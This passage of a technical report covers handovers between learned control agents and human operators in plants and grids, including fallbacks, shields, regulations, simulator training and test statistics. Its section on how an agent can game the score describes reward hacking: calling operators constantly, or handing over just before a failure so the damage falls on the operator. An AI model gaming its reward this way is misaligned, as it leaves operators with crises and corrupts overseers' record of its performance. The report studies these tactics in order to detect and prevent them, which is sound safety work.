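The fallback removed most of the harm, but at the stricter setting it intervened in three quarters of the episodes. The tests focused on unusual conditions such as load surges and falsified sensor readings, so the fallback would presumably intervene less often in ordinary service. If it intervened as often there, a company would have to question whether the learned agent was useful.

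The optimisation program plans only one step ahead, so it may empty a battery that the network needs in the evening. It also uses the same readings as the agent, so if someone has falsified them, its settings may be wrong too. No operator took part in the tests, so the results don't show whether people could have followed the switches between the two controllers.

Some processes have no good fallback. At Yokkaichi, where no conventional controller had managed the task, a fallback might only be able to bring the column to a safe idle state.

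### Runtime shields

A shield leaves the agent in control but checks each action before it reaches the plant. Malik (2026) built one for a simulated grid (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*). The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the agent does nothing in that step.

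Malik tested it in 20 episodes that each began with the loss of a line. An episode could last up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours if each step represents five minutes. The third agent in the table chose only between doing nothing and disconnecting a single line.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
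| Shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Restricted choice of actions and shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival for the ordinary agent, but peak line loading still averaged 114% of the limit. This contradicts Malik's description of the shield as enforcing hard limits whatever the agent does. A shield can block a harmful action, but if a line has just failed, doing nothing may also cause an overload. Choosing among fewer, simpler actions seems to have helped at least as much as the shield.

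On a larger grid that the agents had not trained on, the shield made almost no difference. The unshielded agent also survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 88%, while the full system reached 87% and blocked 12.4 actions per episode. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its charts and is inconsistent about the number of test episodes, so its results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

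A monitor could start a handover based on the number of blocked actions, for example by calling the operator after two in an hour. The ordinary agent had an action blocked about once every seven steps, compared with once every 800 for the restricted agent. The screen should also show the operator each blocked action, or she will see an agent that is "acting" while nothing changes.

### The human as the fallback

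People who want the operator to take over first usually argue from responsibility. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) argues that people are always responsible for what a system does, even while the automation is in control, so they must be able to take full control of it. People who argue this way often also assume, without saying so, that the operator will succeed when she takes over.

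Operators' responsibility for the outcome is a sound reason to give them the power to take over from the agent, but it doesn't ensure that they have the time, awareness and skill to do so. Those vary by plant and by shift. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), who include staff of grid, rail and air traffic companies, support a way back to manual control but call it an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

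They propose to make the missing premise true by giving the operator a more active job. She would be a "director" who sets goals for several agents, such as reducing the load in one region by 20%, and the agents would work out the steps. This should keep her more engaged than passive monitoring does, but it would give her no practice at the steps, which she would have to carry out herself if the agents failed.

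### A simple controller first

Alternatively, a fallback controller can take over at once, and the operator can take over from it when she is ready. This makes sense only if some faults develop faster than people can respond, a simple controller can keep the process under control in conditions the agent could not handle, and something can reliably trigger the switch.

The final phase of the Iberian blackout lasted five seconds, which settles the first claim for power grids. The second depends on the plant, as Yokkaichi shows. The trigger is the hardest to guarantee, because the agent stays in charge if the monitor misses an unfamiliar situation. Railways rely less on detection. Mussi and colleagues point out that railway signalling works independently of any system that reschedules trains, so a bad rescheduling decision causes delays but no collision. A plant's safety system gives similar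 protection against the dangers its designers foresaw.

A successful fallback can also make the operator's position worse. If it holds the column steady for an hour, the operator may treat the problem as solved while the cause remains. The fallback should therefore raise an alarm when it takes over and show how long it can keep the process safe.

### An agent that acts without the operator

The most controversial proposal would let the agent act when the operator is overloaded, or even act against her instructions. Its supporters can draw on learning to defer to argue that if the agent is more likely to be right than a tired operator in an alarm flood, passing her the decision makes an accident more likely.

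The argument depends on the agent recognising both its own limits and the operator's. The agent's estimate of its own ability is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which are also the most likely cause of the flood. Measuring the operator's limits is no easier. Mussi and colleagues suggest that assistants could use bodily signals to estimate stress and adjust what they show the operator. In the formaldehyde experiment, most such signals did not differ between people with and without the adviser, so they are a poor basis for taking away an operator's authority.

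Acting before the operator answers is also different from overruling her. If she has not answered and the column will flood within minutes, a preset cut in the feed does little harm and she can reverse it. Few people would object, especially if she had approved the rule beforehand. But an agent that overrules an instruction she has just given removes the only check on its own mistakes. Safety systems do overrule operators, but only under fixed conditions that engineers have reviewed, and a learned policy has no such reviewed conditions. Mirsky and colleagues likewise hold that an agent's wider autonomy should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen.

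In most plants, a simple controller should handle anything too fast for a person, and the operator should be able to take over from it at any time. The agent should act alone only to take reversible actions that give the operator more time.

### Three modes of interaction

AI4REALNET divides human-AI interaction into three modes, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe:

- In AI-assisted full human control, software gathers information and may offer options, but a person carries out every action. GridOptions works only in this mode.
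- In joint decision-making, the operator and the AI can both decide and act, and each has to be aware of what the other is doing.
- In full AI-based control, the operator directs autonomous functions and ideally never has to intervene in them.

In the first mode, the human is a natural fallback because she is already operating the grid. In joint decision-making, the framework doesn't specify whose command counts if the human and the AI act on the same line, so the company has to decide. In full AI-based control, the framework requires the system to fall back after a fault to lower levels of automation, where people can intervene in the finest detail. The operators who normally do the least manual work would therefore have to do the most detailed kind. Having a simple controller take over from the AI first would give them time to prepare.

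### Handing control back

Zhang's fallback repeats its test at every step, so the agent resumes control as soon as the estimate of unfamiliarity drops below the threshold. If the feed's benzene content wavered between 59% and 61%, the same rule with a limit of 60% could switch controllers dozens of times in a night. Engineers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the agent than for removing it. For example, the agent might lose control above 60% and become eligible to resume only after the benzene content had stayed below 57% for half an hour.

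A return to familiar readings may make the agent eligible to resume control, but it shows only that the agent has seen such conditions before, not that the fault has gone. The operator should decide whether to hand control back, since she knows what she has changed, and the monitor should be able to block the handover. If the agent itself malfunctioned, for example after a faulty update, an engineer should have to clear it first. The agent's own output should not count in the decision, because it would look equally confident whether or not the agent was fit to resume control.

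A trial in advisory mode would let the operator compare the agent's recommendations with her own settings before she hands back control. If she holds the steam at 50% and the agent recommends 68%, either one of them is wrong or they are pursuing different aims, and she should find out which before going ahead. If she does hand back control, the agent should start from 50% and move by no more than one percentage point a minute. The full change would then take at least 18 minutes, during which she can stop it.

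The operator may also have made promises that no sensor records. If she has told the next unit to expect less benzene until 4.00, or sent a colleague to drain a line, the agent will act as though neither had happened. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that software keep a list of outstanding commitments. In a control room, the operator could enter her commitments as limits on the agent before it resumes.

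After a takeover, operators are under pressure to hand control back to the agent too early, because they are tired, the company is losing the energy savings, and the agent has worked for years. A company can counter this by requiring an entry on the cause of each takeover before the agent can resume, even if the entry is only "cause unknown, process stable for an hour".

### Laws and official guidance

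Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The safe-state requirement matters most for handovers, and a stop button that froze 13 valves in a drifting crude oil unit would arguably not meet it.

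None of this binds control rooms yet. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation has moved them to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight duties did not change and that some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The later date fits the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in which the Act takes full effect in 2028. The lawyer Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says that the EU has only given itself more time.

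The Act's critical infrastructure category includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. An agent that saves steam in a rubber plant may fall outside that category, even though operators might have to take over from it in an emergency.

Under section 50.54 of the US federal nuclear regulations, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls, and a licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor runs. A licensed senior operator must approve any emergency departure from the plant's licence conditions. These rules don't forbid automatic control, which reactors have long used as part of their approved designs, but they do forbid leaving an agent alone at the controls. In May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish revising its regulations by November 2026,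 so plant staff need to check the wording now in force.

In North America, NERC's standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others. Power stations and local networks must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. Another standard, PER-003, requires certified people in real-time operating positions. A company could let an agent recommend an instruction, or perhaps carry it out, but would still need a certified person on shift.

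The most specific official advice on AI in plants is a non-binding document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from other allied countries. It advises companies to keep people involved in critical decisions, to make sure AI can fail without disrupting the plant, and not to use language models for safety decisions. It also warns that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

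These provisions give a person authority, and some require a safe way to stop, but none specifies how many minutes the person must have to respond or what the agent should do if she doesn't. Each company has to write those rules for its own plant, including which controller takes over, which actions the agent may take alone, and who can let it resume.

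## Training and testing handovers

A company can write rules for which controller takes over and who may let the agent resume, but it needs practice and tests to find out whether its operators and agent can follow those rules.

### Simulator exercises for operators

Operators need practice with agents that fail without warning, fail after a warning, or are confidently wrong. To stage a silent failure on the benzene column, the instructor freezes the feed analyser's reading at 50% benzene and raises the feed's actual benzene content to 75% without telling anyone. No alarm sounds, so the operator has to notice the rising pressure drop herself. The instructor records when she first looks at it and when she cuts the steam.

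If the analyser works and the agent sends its warning at 2.12, the operator can easily notice the problem. The exercise then tests the rest of the takeover, such as whether she takes control of the reflux as well as the steam, how far she cuts them, and whether the column settles before it floods.

In the test of how operators handle confident but wrong advice, the agent recommends more steam and the screen shows 95% confidence, but the pressure drop contradicts the recommendation. The operator passes if she reads the pressure drop and rejects the advice.

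Most sessions should contain no failure. Operators who meet a failing agent in every session will learn to take over at the first odd valve movement, and at Yokkaichi the agent's odd movements were often correct. Some sessions should therefore include an agent that does something unusual but correct. Silent failures should come late in long sessions, because operators are still watching closely five minutes after the start.

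Afterwards, the instructor should replay the run and show the true feed composition beside the readings the operator saw. Otherwise, an operator who never noticed the failure will leave the simulator trusting the agent more than before.

### What people learn from seeing an aid fail

Staging failures in training takes simulator time, which a company could save by warning trainees about them instead. A 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, compared the two methods in AutoCAMS, the simulated space capsule. In the experiment, 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the diagnostic aid. Participants who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not.

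Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), studied a different failure, in which the aid did not report a fault. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, who had all practised finding faults by hand and been told that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

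| | Met missed faults in training | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages for the first missed fault are consistent with 2 of 11 students in one group and 8 of 10 in the other, a large difference, but the groups were very small. By the second missed fault, the students who had only heard a warning had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In a plant, learning it that way might mean flooding a column.

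Training with silent failures did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also cite exploratory data suggesting that students who had met wrong diagnoses did not look around more while the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. An operator who has practised only with silent failures may therefore still accept confident wrong advice, so a plant should include both kinds of failure in training.

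One early failure also protected the 88 students in a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Both experiments tested people within hours of the exposure, so they don't show whether the effect lasts through months of quiet shifts.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is consistent with the experiments, where some students still made the error after exposure. Staged failures are worth the simulator time because they make errors less frequent, but engineers should design the handover assuming that some trained operators will miss the problem.

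### Building handover into the agent's training

If engineers reward an agent only for running the column, it will not learn when to call for help. They can include the handover in the score for each training episode:

R = V − c·K − H

V is the value of the production, K is the number of calls to the operator, and c is the penalty for each call. H is the damage done by the time the process is stable again, whether the agent or the operator was in control. An early call is then worthwhile because it reduces H.

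To calculate H, the simulator needs a model of the operator. After a call, the model waits for a delay drawn at random from the response times of real crews, which might have a median of eight minutes, with one in 20 longer than 20 minutes. It then carries out a rescue, sometimes making a typical error such as taking over the steam but forgetting the reflux. Engineers can also make it respond more slowly after several false calls. Over thousands of episodes, the agent can learn that a call five minutes before flooding is nearly worthless.

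Handbacks, in which an operator returns control to the agent, need their own training and tests. Training episodes usually start from a steady process, but an operator who has just rescued a column may leave it in a state the agent has never trained on, perhaps with the steam at 50%, too much liquid on the trays and the reflux still in manual. Engineers can record the states in which crews leave the simulator and start some training episodes from them. In some of these episodes, one valve should stay fixed so that the agent learns to run the column while an operator keeps control of part of it. Engineers should exclude the states left by a few crews from training and use them to test the agent.

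### How an agent can game the score

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the engineers did not intend.

If calls are free, constant calling scores best, because some call will always turn out to have come before the failure. The 2021 grid competition counted an alarm as valid if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a failure. A clock that rang every 50 minutes would meet that condition every time and ring about 14 times in a 12-hour shift. With k evenly spaced calls per shift, such a clock would warn before a share of failures of about

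50k / 720

or 7% for one call per shift. To expose constant calling, engineers can run the agent through uneventful shifts, count its calls, and compare its share of failures warned with that of a clock that rings equally often. An agent that makes one call per shift and warns before 60% of failures has learned something. One that makes ten and warns before 70% has done no better than the clock.

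An agent can also hand over just before a failure, so that the damage occurs while the operator is in control. Suppose the agent's score drops by 100 points if a column floods and by 2 for a call to the operator, and rises by 0.1 for each extra minute the agent stays in control. The operator saves the column in 90% of cases if she has 23 minutes and in 10% if she has five.

| When the agent calls | Score if the episode ends at the handover | Score if it ends when the column is stable or flooded |
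|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes before flooding | −2 | −12 |
| 5 minutes before flooding | −0.2 | −90.2 |

Under the shorter accounting, the late call scores higher because the agent collects 18 more minutes of reward and leaves the operator to deal with the flood. Engineers can detect such delays by saving the simulator's state every minute and restarting it from each saved state with a slow operator in control. If 2.17 was the last time at which the operator could have saved the column, and the agent called at 2.30, the call was 13 minutes late. In the running plant, the company should count any failure soon after a handover in the agent's record as well as the operator's.

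The operator model itself is a less obvious loophole. If the simulated operator nearly always succeeds, the agent will learn to hand over every hard case, and real operators would fail to solve them. Engineers can check for this by running the trained agent with slower and clumsier operator models and comparing the results, but only tests with real crews can show whether any of the models is realistic.

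Separate software could give the warning instead. Bessa's *AINETUS* lists a component that predicts the agent's failures as part of AI4REALNET's grid assistant. If engineers train a predictor only on whether its warnings are correct, it isn't rewarded for extra minutes of production. It could still call operators too often, so it needs the same comparison with a clock.

### Tests of grid agents

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, one of the broadest plans for testing such agents, sets out two validation campaigns. Its 62 indicators and 12 scenarios cover technical performance, robustness and the balance between human and AI. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, special software agents simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the researchers measure how well the AI recovers.

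Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, describe the method for power grids. Their software disturbs the readings an agent receives but not the simulated grid itself. For example, the agent might see a line at 60% of its limit when the line is actually at 95%. They measure robustness by the agent's stability and loss of reward, and resilience by its recovery after performance drops.

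Giving the agent a false reading from the grid, such as 60% when the true value is 95%, is a good way to produce silent failures, since the agent's software still works. For a handover test, engineers would also have to decide what the operator sees. If her screen also shows 60%, she can't catch the error without a second source. If it shows 95%, the test measures whether she notices that the agent has a different reading.

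The project runs until March 2027. In May 2026, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* listed publications on this method and on a user test of GridOptions, but none with results from the validation campaigns. The plan is a useful list of what to measure, but it provides no evidence yet that operators can take over from these agents.

### TenneT's user test of GridOptions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions in TenneT's control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks. None failed a task, four needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69.

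Three of the eight then worked more freely with the tool while the researchers recorded them. They rated its usability at 92 and their workload at 0, the lowest possible score. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done very well on the tasks, so these ratings probably overstate how good the tool is. The workload score also indicates that the test was very calm.

Viebahn and colleagues introduced a measure of how closely operators follow the sequence of looking, deciding and clicking that the designers expected, and found a 100% match. That is a good result when the tool is right, but an operator who receives bad advice has to leave the expected sequence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not include poor advice or a stressful situation, and that the operators made too few mistakes to show how they would recover from one. The study is good evidence that TenneT's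 operators can use the tool on an ordinary day. A second round with a few deliberately bad options would show whether operators notice them.

### Validation in the nuclear industry

Nuclear regulators have long required tests of the whole control room with people in it. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human factors in plant designs, calls the final test integrated system validation. The company seeking approval tests crews who represent the plant's future operators in a realistic simulator, using a sample of normal operations, accidents, and failures of instruments and displays. The company must set the pass criteria beforehand and resolve the problem behind any failure before the regulator accepts the design.

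Most of this validation would suit a learned agent. Fixing the criteria in advance is especially important, because a company that has already paid for an agent will be tempted to call a slow takeover acceptable. But the validation applies to a finished design, and an agent changes whenever engineers retrain it, so a plant would have to repeat at least part of the test for each new version.

Licensed crews are scarce, so the NRC has also run experiments with other people. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that much of the agency's human factors guidance rests on research from fields such as aviation and defence. In 2012 the NRC therefore began a programme to collect nuclear-specific data on a cheap simulator. Novices took part in the first three experiments. The fourth used formerly licensed operators and added a full-scale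 simulator, and the agency says it further validated the earlier findings.

Real operators can reach a good outcome by many routes, which makes their results hard to compare. The method narrows the task by having a former operator on the research team play the senior member of the crew and keep everyone on the same route. This makes novices useful for comparing displays or alarm sounds, but much less useful for testing takeovers, where the crew has to work out for itself what is wrong and who should do what.

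The programme's two most recent experiments compared automation that asks for consent with automation that acts unless someone objects. Watkins and colleagues found that the more independent kind did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it, particularly on simple tasks, and that it made people faster on only some tasks. Physiological measurements showed effects that did not appear in the questionnaires, so a plant should not judge a handover by asking operators whether it felt manageable.

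### Crews simulated by language models

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, replaced the crew with a language model. Three copies play a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator, each given a description of its knowledge, rank and habits under stress. The software feeds them the events of the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and they discuss what to do. The same model then scores the transcript, for example on how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how often the crew ignored a member's concern.

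Simulating crews addresses a gap in SPAR-H, which multiplies factors for each task and has no direct way to represent a junior operator who keeps quiet because the supervisor is certain. That silence could spoil a takeover if the supervisor insists on leaving the agent in control. It is also practical to simulate hundreds of crews.

But the results give little reason to trust them as substitutes for people. A run passed if it matched the historical accident on several measures, and 10 of 23 usable runs did so for Three Mile Island and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl. Another eight runs produced no usable scores. In the runs that passed, the Three Mile Island crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to find the right diagnosis, against 138 in the real accident. This match is weak evidence of realism, because a run could pass only if the delay was between 100 and 170 minutes, a range centred on 135.

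A hidden moderator also took part in every run and privately corrected the models when they departed from history. At both plants, it most often corrected them for reasoning better than the real crew had. Without these corrections, the simulated crews would probably make a takeover look easier than it is, and for a new agent there is no historical record to correct them against. The role descriptions also specified who tends to defer to whom, so the deference in the transcripts partly reflects those descriptions.

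Engineers could still use crews simulated by language models to rehearse a test before running it with human operators. If three models interpret the same warning differently, its wording probably needs work. But a simulated crew's success should not count as evidence that human crews will succeed.

### A test protocol for the benzene column

A company could combine the useful parts of these methods by first running the agent and an operator model through several thousand simulated shifts. Most shifts would be uneventful, and the rest would include unfamiliar feeds, false sensor readings, stuck valves and faults in the middle of an alarm flood. Engineers would use these runs to measure the agent's warnings and identify the scenarios in which it does worst.

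The plant's own crews would then face six scenarios in random order, spread over several training days:

- a silent failure
- a failure with a warning
- confident wrong advice
- a warning during an alarm flood
- an agent that behaves oddly but correctly
- a handback after a rescue

Each crew would also handle comparable faults using the plant's ordinary controls, with the agent switched off. Half the crews would start with the agent and half without it, so that practice doesn't bias the comparison between the two conditions.

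| Measure | How to calculate it | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures warned | Failures with a warning early enough for a slow crew, divided by all failures | At least 95% |
| Lead time | Minutes from the warning to the last moment when action still helps | At least 20 in nine cases out of ten |
| False calls per shift | Calls after which the column would have stayed safe under the agent | At most 1 |
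| Time to stabilise | Minutes from the warning until all readings have stayed in range for 15 minutes | Slowest crew under 40 |
| Worst state reached | Highest pressure drop as a share of the flooding limit | Below 90% |

The limits are invented, and each plant would have to set its own before the test. Engineers can identify false calls by running a copy of the simulation with the agent still in control and checking whether anything goes wrong. A silent failure gives no warning, so the time to stabilise should be measured from the fault. The worst state matters because two crews can both steady the column in 30 minutes even though one came within a few millibars of flooding it.

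The comparison without the agent should cover a whole year's upsets. Suppose the operators of the earlier column, which has 40 upsets a year, mishandle 2% of them without an agent, or 0.8 a year. An agent that resolves 95% leaves the operators two a year. Even if they are out of practice and mishandle 20% of those, the column has 0.4 failures a year. The agent increases failures only if the operators mishandle more than 40% of the upsets left to them. This assumes that the agent handles its own 38 upsets safely and that the failures are equally serious, and the test should check both assumptions.

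### How many clean handovers are enough

Suppose every handover in the test succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A company that wants to show a failure rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 handovers without a failure. If one handover fails, the company needs about 475 in total.

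| Test with no failures | Handovers | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight crews, one scenario each | 8 | 31% |
| Eight crews, four scenarios each | 32 | 9% |
| Fifteen crews, four scenarios each | 60 | 5% |
| Sixty crews, five scenarios each | 300 | 1% |

The table uses the exact formula for small n, where 3/n is too high. The disputed Halden experiment had eight crews, and many plants have only about five shifts. A perfect result from such a test is compatible with one in eleven takeovers failing.

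The true position is somewhat worse, because handovers by the same crew are not independent. If each crew handles m of them and the results within a crew have a correlation of ρ, the n handovers are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With eight crews, four scenarios each and a correlation of 0.3, the 32 handovers are worth about 17, and the upper bound rises to 16%.

Five crews could perform 60 handovers each, but by the tenth they would expect the agent to fail, and the test would no longer measure how they respond to a surprise. Companies that use the same agent could pool their results. Twelve plants with five crews each would need only five handovers per crew to reach the same total of 300, although differences between the plants' columns would make the results less convincing than 300 handovers at one plant.

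Testing the agent's part separately also helps. If the agent warned in time before all of 3,000 simulated failures, the upper bound on its rate of missed warnings would be 0.1%, provided the simulator is realistic. The operators' failure rate could still be as high as 9% after 32 handovers without a failure. With two takeovers a year, a 9% rate means one failed takeover every five or six years, and a 1% rate means one every 50 years. A company might accept the higher rate if a failure only spoils a day's production. If a failure could start a fire, a few dozen successful handovers are not enough evidence to rely on the operator as the last safeguard.
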